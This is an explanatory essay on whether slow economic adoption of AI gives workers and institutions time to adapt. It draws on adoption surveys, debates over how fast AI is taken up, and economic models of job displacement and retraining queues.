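# Does slow economic uptake of AI give societies time to adapt?

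## The claim that slow uptake buys time

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do many things that few people yet use them for. A firm may be able to buy a capable system years before its staff use it every day, and a court or a hospital may take longer still. Steam engines, electricity and personal computers spread with a similar delay. Economists call these general-purpose technologies. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, describes such technologies as ones that spread widely, keep improving and set off a cascade of further inventions. He thinks AI looks increasingly likely to become one. Many people who worry about AI's effects on jobs and institutions take some comfort in the delay, because they think slow uptake gives workers, firms and governments time to adjust.

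### The terms, with home internet as an example

Capability is what the best existing systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. In the early 1990s a modem could already connect a house to the internet, though few houses had one. Uptake is the actual use of a technology, and it has breadth (how many people use it) and depth (how much of their work it does). A family that dialled up once a week added to the breadth of internet use but hardly to its depth. The difference between breadth and depth matters for generative AI, which produces text, images and code, because *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that its use at work is "widespread but shallow".

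The uptake lag is the time between when a capability first exists and when it is in ordinary use. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes this lag for people who went online in the 1990s. Computers cost too much at first. People tried the internet at work or at a friend's house, bought a computer when prices fell, and used the slow connection sparingly until there was more to see online. The share of households online usually follows what economists call an S-curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when few households remain offline.

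Adaptation means changes in skills, jobs, firms, laws and public services that reduce the harm or raise the benefit of a technology. Learning to recognise fraudulent emails counts as adaptation, but buying a modem does not. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation more strictly, as lowering the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion, so that the same amount of use does less damage than before. Adaptation can be reactive, after people have come to harm, or proactive, before they do. People who hope that slow uptake will give societies time to adapt mostly have the proactive kind in mind.

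Early internet users adapted largely without extra effort, because they learned to use the network safely as their use of it grew. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI users no longer have this advantage. A company can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people on the day it launches. Waiting for access therefore explains little of the lag in AI uptake, and most of the rest is the time that people and organisations take to change how they work.

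### Who makes the claim, and on what conditions

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to outdo people at almost everything within a few years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he responds to the objection that most industries will be slow to use AI by writing that "diffusion effects merely buy us time". His forecast already includes some delay. He predicts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, even though he suspects that systems able to do most or all jobs will exist in much less than five. He also doubts that the delay will be as long as people predict. He writes that businesses are adopting AI much faster than any earlier technology, and that startups will either help slow companies adopt it or displace them. He describes his own proposals, including progressive taxation and reassigning staff within firms,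 as ways to buy time too, and he hopes that AI can by then help restructure markets.

Barr presents the claim by contrasting two scenarios. In one, AI spreads at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies or a bit faster, education and training choices adjust, many workers retrain, and the economy avoids large and widespread joblessness. In the other, capabilities grow exponentially, firms adopt them extremely fast, layoffs soar, and the result is what he calls a "jobless boom". Because the scenarios differ in how fast the technology improves as well as in how fast firms adopt it, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in joblessness comes from slow uptake.

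Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) expect workers and policymakers to have more time to adapt if AI systems remain narrow, capabilities improve gradually and adoption is slow. In their *International AI Safety Report*, a research review to which more than 100 experts contributed, they also list factors that could slow adoption even while capabilities advance quickly, such as organisational friction, the work of connecting AI to existing computer systems, and cost. But they tie the extra time to all three conditions together, two of which concern the technology itself. They leave open what happens when only adoption is slow, which is the case where people most often claim that slow uptake buys time.

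The argument that societies will have time to adapt doesn't always depend on slow uptake. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to grade the output of 41 language models, the systems behind chatbots, on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. They found that AI improves on short and long tasks together (a "rising tide") rather than going from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on one band of tasks at a time (a "crashing wave"). When a task took a person ten times as long, the share of answers that a manager would accept without edits fell by only about 6.6 percentage points, and newer models improved on short and long tasks by roughly equal amounts. The paper concludes that the change will be predictable, "giving policymakers time to adapt". However, it also projects that, if recent trends persist, the best models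 will complete 88–97% of these tasks at a minimally sufficient quality by 2030. Because this argument relies on technical progress being predictable, it could hold even if firms adopted every new model at once.

### Four stages from invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton University, offer the most developed account of why uptake should be slow. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that people should think about it as they do electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to be profound but gradual, even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. They think the main obstacles to uptake lie outside the technology, so a disappointing new model wouldn't support their view and a breakthrough wouldn't undermine it.

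Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages and give an example, a measure and some speed limits for each.

| Stage | Example | Measure | A limit on its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers herd around the same ideas |
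| Innovation, which turns capabilities into products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a product helps its users | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

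Turning a model into a product is harder than test scores suggest. A model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Users also expect software to do the same thing every time, and language models do not. In an interview with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan said that developers were still in the early stages of working out how to reconcile this unreliability with what people expect of software.

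Early adoption then depends on how quickly people change their habits, as users learn by trial which tasks suit the tool, what can go wrong and how to work around it. In 2025, nearly a year after "thinking" models reached ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor use this figure to show that having access to a tool doesn't mean people use it.

According to Narayanan, adaptation takes longest because whole industries and sometimes laws have to change, which no user or firm can do alone. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the evident drawbacks of not updating it.

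The later stages also hold back the earlier ones. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to put it to work first. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason. This constraint is probably weaker in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers and a system can train without customers.

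Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades", while Amodei gives a range of one to five years for effects on entry-level office jobs. Both accept that use of AI lags behind its capabilities, but they disagree about the length of the lag by something like a factor of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves recursively, with each generation building a better one.

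Narayanan and Kapoor use "adaptation" more broadly than Bernardi and colleagues do. An insurer that reorganises its claims department so that AI can do most of the work has adapted in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, even if it dismisses half the staff. Bernardi and colleagues would count only changes that reduce the harm. But both kinds of change depend on many of the same managers, schools and legislatures. Where uptake is slow because laws and organisations change slowly, the changes that reduce harm may be slow for the same reason, which is a problem for the claim that slow uptake buys time.

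### A later start or a slower pace

People who say that slow uptake buys time conflate a later start with a slower pace. A later start delays the whole change without altering its pace, which shifts the S-curve to the right. A slower pace stretches the curve, spreading the same change over more years so that less of it happens in any one year.

Suppose a technology displaces two million workers a year for five years, and the economy can retrain and re-employ only one million a year, which is its adjustment capacity. The number of people waiting for new work grows by a million each year. After five years, five million people are waiting, and it takes another five years to re-employ them all.

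If the displacement began five years later and nobody used the extra time to prepare, the same queue would form, only later. If governments and employers used that time to double the adjustment capacity, no queue would form. Even without preparation, no queue would form if the displacement began on the original date but took ten years, at a million workers a year.

The benefit of a later start depends mostly on how people use the extra time, but a slower pace of adoption can help even a society that makes no special preparations. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) presents an economic model in which faster adoption creates a temporary bottleneck and more displaced workers leave the labour force permanently. Either form of delay also postpones whatever good the technology does, and anyone who welcomes slow uptake has to count that against it.

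Low use today is equally consistent with a gradual rise over thirty years and with a long flat period followed by a steep rise, so it cannot be used to tell which kind of delay is under way.

### The five premises

To get from "uptake is slow" to "societies will have time to adapt", the argument needs five premises.

1. Uptake is slow. The lag has to run to many years, in depth as well as breadth. Barr thinks that AI adoption may be much faster than that of earlier general-purpose technologies; Narayanan and Kapoor reply that common measures of adoption confuse having a tool with using it. If this premise fails, adaptation has to keep up with capability itself. Any extra time would then have to come from deliberate delay, such as the pacing of deployment that Bengio and colleagues list among possible remedies.

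2. A slower pace lowers the cost of adapting. The invented example builds this in by capping how many workers the economy can re-employ in a year. Suppose instead that each displaced worker loses the same amount however many others lose their jobs at the same time. Stretching the change would then spread the same losses over more years and hold back the benefits as well. Delay could still give people a chance to prepare, but the slower pace would add nothing of its own.

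3. People notice what is coming and use the time. Bengio and colleagues warn that evidence of AI's effects on work will probably emerge gradually, which makes it hard to judge when to act. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, makes a parallel point about dangerous capabilities. Toner, who works on AI policy, describes an "adaptation buffer", a limited window between the first clear sight of such a capability and its wide availability, and stresses that the window helps only if people fill it with ambitious and urgent projects. If nobody uses the time, a later start is worth almost nothing. A slower pace keeps some value, since workers retire and change jobs every year whatever governments do.

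4. The economy absorbs unused capability gradually. While use lags behind, an overhang builds up, meaning capability that firms could use profitably but do not yet use. The premise is that it comes into use a little at a time. If it comes in a rush, the quiet years turn out to have been only a later start, with a bigger change at the end of them because capability kept growing in the meantime.

5. The harms arrive through economic uptake. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, not when developers build it. The premise has to go further than that, because a tool can do damage long before most of the economy uses it. Mass unemployment needs mass use. A phishing attack, in which a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails and get into a company's systems, needs one user. For harms of that sort, slow uptake in hospitals and insurance offices protects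 nobody, and the time available depends on how soon the capability reaches people who would abuse it. Toner puts that interval at often only a couple of years, from the point when a task needs a world-class computing cluster to the point when it runs on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip.

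## How widely and how deeply AI is used

By the spring of 2026 most working-age Americans used generative AI, but by their own estimates it saved them only about one working hour in fifty. Uptake looks fast when measured by the number of users but slow when measured by how much work AI does for them. The premise that uptake is slow should therefore be tested separately for breadth and depth.

### Breadth

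Bick and colleagues survey about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. In May 2026, 62% of this age group used generative AI, and 45% of workers used it for their jobs. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts data from the same survey, finds that nearly four in ten workers had used it for work in the past week, up from about three in ten in late 2024. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound because people may not notice AI built into other software.

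Official surveys of firms mostly give lower figures, but these are rising quickly. The American figures below are from the Census Bureau, as reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and the British ones are from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The German figures are from Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and the Finnish ones are from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

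| Country | Earlier share of firms using AI | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| United Kingdom | about 12% (September 2023) | about 35% (June 2026) |
| Germany | 26% (2025) | 37% (2026) |
| Finland | 38% (2025) | 55% (spring 2026) |

The American figures are lower partly because the British and German ones leave out firms with fewer than ten staff. Across the European Union, 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies used AI or algorithmic management, though in a limited and experimental way, according to a Eurobarometer survey reported in Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI*.

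### Why the surveys disagree

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve paper, compares three American surveys from the end of 2025 that put AI adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%. These figures can all be right because the surveys count different things.

Estimates of AI uptake depend on whether they count firms or workers. In a hypothetical town with ten firms, nine have 5 workers each and the tenth has 155. Only the big firm has bought AI, and 60 of its staff use it. Uptake is 10% if one counts firms, 30% if one counts workers who use AI, and 78% if one counts workers whose employer has it. American employment is also concentrated in large firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms, while those with 250 or more make up less than 1% but employ 56% of the workforce. Allen's 18% is a share of firms, the 41% is the share of workers who use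 generative AI, and the 78% is the share who work at a firm that has adopted AI of some kind. Weighting alone can nearly double a result. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* reports that the Census survey gives 18% when every firm counts equally and 32% when firms count in proportion to their staff.

The wording of the question matters about as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) traces the share answering yes from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Among manufacturers it more than doubled, presumably because a factory that used AI only in its marketing department could now say yes. Joining the two series would show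 a surge that did not happen. The series will soon break again: *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that an executive order has led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026. The October figures above predate that change.

Estimates of AI use also depend on who answers the survey. In Britain 55% of employees say they use AI for work or education, while 35% of firms report using it. Some staff use chatbots without their managers knowing. Senior executives give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in four countries and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. Allen suspects that executives may feel some pressure to report AI use. These differences make the level of uptake uncertain, but the trend within any one survey is more reliable, and every series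 with a consistent question shows use rising.

### Depth

The most direct measure of depth is the share of working time that AI affects. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), which draws on the survey that Bick and colleagues use, puts workers' self-reported time savings at 2.2% of all US work hours in early 2026, up from 1.6% a year earlier. New users could account for nearly all of this growth, because the share of workers using generative AI rose by 31% in the year to November 2025 and the time saved rose by about a third over roughly the same period. The average user's weekly hours with AI at work have stayed flat since late 2024.

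Daily use is also uncommon. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

To measure how deeply workers use AI, Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI. But the share of people doing a task who used AI for it was above half in fewer than 3% of tasks. The highest share was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. People with the same job and the same tools available often differ in whether they use them.

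The Office for National Statistics finds that, among British firms with ten or more staff that use AI, only 10% use it extensively. That is about 3.5% of all British firms of that size. The 10% figure is rough because the question about extensive use is new and large firms often answered that they were unsure. The average firm using AI used 1.4 kinds of it in late 2023 and 1.6 in June 2026.

How much people delegate is harder to measure, but the evidence on it points the other way. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) classified conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The share in which users handed over a complete task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. Among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, 77% of use was automation. These figures cover only Claude use, so they cannot show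 how much of the economy's work people have delegated. But counting hours can miss delegation. By that measure, a worker who spends an hour drafting with a chatbot appears to be a deeper user than one who spends two minutes assigning a day's work to an agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own. Flat hours per user could therefore hide some deepening of use.

Few British firms used AI agents in 2025. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, a survey from that year, found that 16% of firms used AI at all. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), a summary of the survey, reports that 7% of those adopters used agents, or roughly 1% of all firms. Agents have improved a great deal since, so this figure is best read as a baseline.

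### The PC and the internet at the same age

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) offers the best comparison with earlier technologies. It counts from each technology's first mass-market product, which for generative AI was ChatGPT in late 2022. After two years, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The figures for earlier technologies were 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the personal computer (PC) after three, the earliest measurement available, according to a Harvard Gazette (2024) report on an earlier round of the survey. The gap is narrower at work. Workers took up AI as fast as the PC according to an earlier version of the paper, and faster according to the latest.

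The researchers modelled their questions on the ones the US government asked about computers from 1984, so the wording is comparable, but using AI could take much less effort. An office that used PCs in 1984 had bought expensive machines and trained people to run them. An AI user in 2024 may have only typed a question into a free website, using a computer and an internet connection that were already there. Counting users therefore overstates AI adoption relative to PCs, because it gives a casual experiment the same weight as a large investment. In late 2024, generative AI assisted with between 1% and 7% of all American work hours, which is consistent with many users being casual.

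Counting reorganised work has the opposite bias. Factories took decades to rearrange themselves around electricity, so a census of reorganised factories four years after the first power stations opened would have found almost none. We should expect any general-purpose technology to score low this early, even one that later spreads quickly. The measure also misses people who hand part of their job to AI while their employer changes nothing, and the gap in AI use between British employees and British firms suggests that many people do this.

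### The dispute over speed

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the data have been misread as showing rapid adoption. They would measure adoption by how many people use a capability, for how long and for what, because they think habits and organisations change at human speed however good the technology gets. They object to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. The comparison is misleading, they say, because social networks are of little use until one's friends join, and Netflix launched as a paid service with few titles. They add that ChatGPT's early users were the curious ones, and that it took another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million. They are also wary of figures on AI use in risky professions. A majority of American doctors use AI, but that includes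 transcribing dictated notes. In 2024 only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, one percentage point more than the year before.

Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied at length to their original essay. He thinks people are already taking up AI unusually fast. Those who agree mostly rely on user counts. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its launch, and 30% about six months later. Appel and colleagues call the speed of adoption unprecedented because AI reached a level of use in two years that the internet took about five to reach.

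The two camps could accept each other's numbers and still disagree, because one measures how deeply AI is used and the other how widely. Some evidence does count against one side or the other. Epoch AI's figures show that the slowdown in adoption after the initial rush to ChatGPT did not last. But daily use is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor care about, and Epoch AI estimates that only 7.4% of Americans use ChatGPT daily.

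Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tiny share of ChatGPT users who used its "thinking" models, but this statistic may also weaken their argument. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a success of product design, which fits their account because they treat turning models into products as a separate stage. But it also means that part of the lag had nothing to do with how fast people learn, since one software change removed it for a huge number of users at once. A better product can't reorganise a hospital in the same way, so the example is stronger evidence about individual habits than about institutions.

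Many AI researchers have expected a long lag too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey in which the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only in 2116. In the previous survey, the date for full automation was 2164. This estimate is weak evidence for any particular lag because it moved by 48 years between surveys, and AI has advanced a great deal since the 2023 survey.

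### What holds uptake back

Bick and colleagues offer a simple model that helps show where the disagreement lies. A worker uses AI for a task when the productivity gain exceeds that worker's cost of adopting it. The cost is the sum of three parts, *μ* + *ξ* + *ε*. Everyone doing the task faces *μ*, for example because the task involves confidential data. The second part, *ξ*, is personal to the worker and might reflect weak computer skills, while *ε* is specific to that worker doing that task.

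Even if most of the barriers lie outside the technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, uptake in this model can rise without those barriers shrinking, because people will put up with retraining and paperwork if the gain is large enough. But a larger gain can't overcome a legal prohibition. The gain to a firm may also stay small, however good the model is, if AI speeds up a step that was never the bottleneck. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant interviewed in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck 2026), says that AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it.

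The need to reorganise is probably the hardest barrier to overcome, because better models do little for a firm that cannot decide who should do what. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared British firms' management scores in 2020 with the technologies they used in 2023. Better-managed firms were more likely to use AI, and the link was stronger than for cloud computing, robotics or specialised software. Because the management scores came three years earlier, AI use is unlikely to have caused them, though some other trait of these firms could explain both. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that differences in uptake between the US and Europe are associated with management practices and with whether employers encourage staff to use AI.

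Appel and colleagues found that complex uses of AI depend on giving the model the right context, which may be scattered across a firm's old systems or known only to its employees. They suggest that some firms will need costly investment to gather it. A better model may cope with messier records, but it would still lack any knowledge that employees haven't recorded.

Better models would make fewer mistakes, but they wouldn't settle who is liable for them. Banks worry that an agent will buy something a customer doesn't want. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity". Insurers, courts and legislators can settle the question, but they work at their own pace. Trust depends partly on who is liable and partly on a record of reliable work, which better models could build.

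Cost seems to limit adoption less than one might expect. Between 7% and 14% of British firms, depending on their size, say that cost has prevented or delayed their adoption of AI. Appel and colleagues found that businesses spend most on the tasks where Claude is capable and valuable, even when they cost more to run. Managers' concern is paying for AI without knowing what they got for the money. Peck describes a dinner of personnel executives at which one participant had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of its benefits.

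Lack of expertise is one of the obstacles British firms cite most, and better models could reduce it directly. Appel and colleagues cite the economist Anton Korinek's observation that AI might itself work out how firms can use it, as skilled workers did for earlier technologies. Better models could also persuade firms that see no use for AI, the reason 71% gave in the 2025 British survey. By June 2026, 41% of British firms with ten or more staff reported no barriers at all. That is more than the share using AI, so at least some firms don't use it despite reporting no barriers.

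The barriers that better models could remove are mostly those that keep people from starting to use AI. The barriers that keep use shallow, above all reorganisation and liability, depend on institutions. Economists told Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, much the same thing in November 2026 and described the use of AI as "wide but shallow" (Central Banking, *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*, 2026).

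### Software, offices, small firms and public services

Software is the clear exception. About 81% of American computer programmers use generative AI at work, and coding made up 36% of Claude's use in 2025. In an article otherwise about companies failing to get value from AI, Peck reports little doubt that it has changed how software engineers work.

AI use varies widely across other office jobs. Nearly 80% of chief executives and personal financial advisers use AI, but only 8% of receptionists and information clerks do. Clerical workers generally use AI less than researchers predicted from their tasks. They are often among the office workers who use it least, even though their tasks seem best suited to it. Bick and colleagues suspect that modest technical skills and privacy rules hold clerical workers back, while people with more autonomy can simply start using AI.

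*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) reports that small and medium-sized firms trail large ones in AI use in every country it examines. In the US, 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in October 2026, against 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. But small firms that do adopt AI may use it more deeply. In Britain, 17% of adopters with fewer than ten staff use AI extensively, compared with 9% of adopters with 250 or more, perhaps because very small firms have little to reorganise. Still, only 6% of small British firms had embedded AI in daily work across the business, according to a survey run with partners that sell software and reported in SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI*.

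AI use is hardest to judge in public services, because business surveys are a poor guide to ministries, courts and state schools. Health care gives some indication. In the US, 27.6% of health and social care businesses used AI in early October 2026, slightly above the average for all firms. But a clinic can adopt AI for paperwork long before it changes how it treats patients. Around 10% of practical nurses use AI, and Bick and colleagues recorded no use for tasks such as collecting specimens from patients.

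### Where uptake is slow

AI use has spread quickly. Americans took up generative AI faster than the PC or the internet, and AI adoption among firms in several European countries is rising by more than ten percentage points a year. Programmers already use AI extensively in their work, so they can't count on slow uptake to give them time to adapt. In most other work, extensive use has been slow to develop so far. Few firms use AI extensively, and few people rely on it every day.

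The evidence cannot establish that the lag will last many years, which the argument requires. ChatGPT is only four years old. The share of American work hours that AI saves rose by about half a percentage point, or a third, in the year to early 2026. If it keeps rising by half a point a year, it will reach 10% around 2040. If it keeps growing by a third each year, it will reach 10% in 2031. Bick and colleagues give a reason to take the faster path seriously. People who have learned to use AI for one task tend to extend it to others, and tens of millions of Americans have now learned to use it for at least one.

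## Why the same change costs less when it comes more slowly

In the earlier example of a queue, ten million people lose their jobs over five years and the economy can re-employ only one million a year. By the time the queue clears in year ten, the displaced workers have waited a combined 25 million years, an average of two and a half years each. If the job losses started later but the economy could still re-employ only one million people a year, that total would be the same. If the same jobs disappeared over twenty years, only half a million people a year would need new work, and nobody would have to wait.

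This arithmetic is the simplest argument for the second premise, that a slower pace lowers the cost of adapting. It leaves out that workers don't wait indefinitely, that training systems slow down before they are full, and that a technology that arrives sooner also brings its benefits sooner. *Too fast to adjust*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, adds these complications to the queue and quantifies them.

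### How faster uptake lengthens the queue

Levy Yeyati fixes the amount of work that AI will eventually automate and varies only how quickly this happens. Let *a* be the share of that eventual automation that firms have already adopted. It grows according to the logistic equation, which produces an S-curve:

d*a*/d*t* = *κa*(1 − *a*)

The constant *κ* sets the speed. Growth is slow at first because *a* is small, and slow again near the end because 1 − *a* is small. The model starts with a tenth of the automation already in place. Firms take 14.6 years to get from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption when *κ* is 0.3, and 4.4 years when *κ* is 1.

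If AI eventually automates a share *s* of all work, the share of the workforce losing their jobs each year is *sκa*(1 − *a*). This peaks at *sκ*/4, when adoption is half complete. The paper sets *s* at 35%. On the slow path, job losses peak after about seven years at 2.6% of the workforce a year. On the fast path, they peak after about two years at nearly 8.8%. Both paths eventually displace 31.5% of the workforce, so any difference in outcomes comes from how concentrated the losses are in time.

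Displaced workers then have to get through retraining. When nobody else is waiting, a worker takes a little under ten months on average to retrain and find a job, going by the records of an American federal training programme. As the queue grows, the number of people who get through each year approaches a ceiling, *Z*, however many are waiting:

*Z*[1 − exp(−*ρU*/*Z*)]

Here *U* is the number of people in the queue and *ρ* is the rate at which they get through without congestion. Delays set in before the system reaches its ceiling. If there are just enough people waiting to fill every place at the normal pace, the average time to get through rises to about fifteen months. With three times that many, it is about two and a half years. In the main scenario, the ceiling is 2.6% of the workforce a year, the same as peak job losses on the slow path. At the peak of the fast path, more than three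 people lose their jobs for every one the system can handle.

Waiting workers sometimes get a chance to leave the labour force, for example through disability insurance or early retirement, and they take it if it looks better than staying. Fast uptake makes staying less attractive because the wait is longer and because the people who retrain enter their new line of work at about the same time, which pushes down wages there.

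Levy Yeyati uses two kinds of American evidence to estimate how readily people give up looking for work. Among displaced workers surveyed in January 2024 who were no longer looking, about 8% had left the labour force and the rest had jobs. The share who had left ranged from 4% of people under 35 to 18% of those aged 55 and over. The second kind of evidence is that when unemployment benefits were extended, ten extra weeks lowered a long-term unemployed person's monthly chance of leaving the labour force from 9.3% by about half a percentage point. The model uses this response to predict how many more people would leave if the queue made staying in the labour force less worthwhile. It assumes that a quarter of the response is lasting, since some people who stop looking later start again.

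### What the faster path costs

| | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Peak job losses, as a share of the workforce per year | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force, main scenario | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| Displaced workers who leave, with half the retraining capacity | 24.4% | 45.3% |

Levy Yeyati tuned the model to match the survey's 8% on the slow path, so the finding is the rise to 26% on the fast path. About 8% of all workers leave the workforce for good on the fast path, compared with 2.5% on the slow one.

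The last row of the table shows the risk of relying on slow uptake alone. With half the training capacity, the slow path drives out almost as many workers as the fast path does with full capacity. A government that let its training system shrink during a slow transition could lose most of the benefit of going slowly.

Because of the queue, each job loss also harms people other than the worker who loses the job. In the example of ten million workers, someone who loses a job one year into the five-year rush waits a year for a place. They also delay each of the eight million people behind them by about thirty seconds, adding another eight years of waiting in total. Economists call a harm like this, which falls on people outside the decision, an externality.

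In Levy Yeyati's model, one more job loss at the peak of the slow path costs the worker the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings and other people in the queue 1.29 years. If the same job loss happens five years later, the cost to others is only 0.46 years, mostly because congestion is easing by then. Doubling retraining capacity cuts the cost to others at the peak to 0.31 years. An employer deciding when to automate has no reason to count these costs. Even an employer that fully compensated its own staff would sometimes automate during the peak when waiting would be better for society.

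The fast path has these costs, but it also delivers the gains from AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that for the earlier gains to cover the extra costs, AI would eventually have to raise labour productivity by 7.2% in terms of welfare, or 12.0% in terms of market output. Of the 12.0%, about 8.1 points come from people leaving the labour force and 3.8 from the time people spend retraining and looking for work. The welfare threshold is lower because people who leave work benefit from their free time, which Levy Yeyati values at 58% of the earnings they forgo. The 58% figure comes from an experiment that offered job applicants different combinations of wages and hours. Valuing free time at 30% instead raises the welfare threshold to 9.5%.

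A further acceleration, from 4.4 years to about 2.2, requires even larger gains to break even, 11.0% in welfare and 17.5% in output. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Old to Adjust*, finds that fast adoption and an ageing workforce together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, and that older workers become discouraged more easily and complete retraining less often. The November model keeps the age mix constant, so it may understate the harm from fast adoption in ageing countries.

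### Why slowness can help without a queue

Workers can benefit from a slower pace even if nobody has to wait for retraining. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models the economy as a set of islands, each standing for a kind of job. A new technology can do the work on some of the islands, and it gets cheaper every year. Wages on those islands fall with its price, because no employer will pay a worker more than the machine costs. Workers move to other islands at a constant rate, however many others are moving. Fewer workers suffer if wages fall slowly, because more of them have left the island before the drop.

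The model is fitted to American workers who held routine jobs in 1985, such as clerks and machine operators. About 2.7% of these workers a year moved into work that automation had not disrupted, and the model has new workers replace another 2% a year. At those rates, nearly 80% of the original workforce would still be in the occupation after five years, but only about 40% after twenty. About twice as many of the original workers would therefore still be there when wages reached their lowest point if the fall took five years instead of twenty.

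Lehr and Restrepo conclude that the best policy would have been a temporary tax on automation. It would start at 7% to 16%, depending on how well households can save and share risks, and gradually fall towards zero. When workers can save, the best policy holds automation back almost completely for the first four or five years. Workers use these years to save and to move before wages fall. This later start helps only because the workers in the model know what is coming.

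Economists can also use the same model to estimate how fast a government should carry out a reform. Colombia cut its import tariffs steeply between 1990 and 1992. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that workers in the industries the tariffs had protected moved elsewhere at only about 3% a year. In the model, the best policy would still have had tariffs at a quarter of their initial level ten years after the reform began. Workers would have had to move at about 20% a year to justify cutting tariffs as fast as Colombia did.

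Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, give another reason to slow automation: workers who lose their jobs often can't borrow. Their income typically falls, then partly recovers after they move to a new occupation. If they could borrow against their later earnings, they could spread the loss over many years. Those who can't have to cut their spending sharply at first, so losing a thousand dollars now hurts them more than gaining a thousand dollars later helps. Firms ignore this when they decide how much to automate, because they compare present and future profits at the market interest rate. They therefore automate too quickly, even by a standard that places no value on equality.

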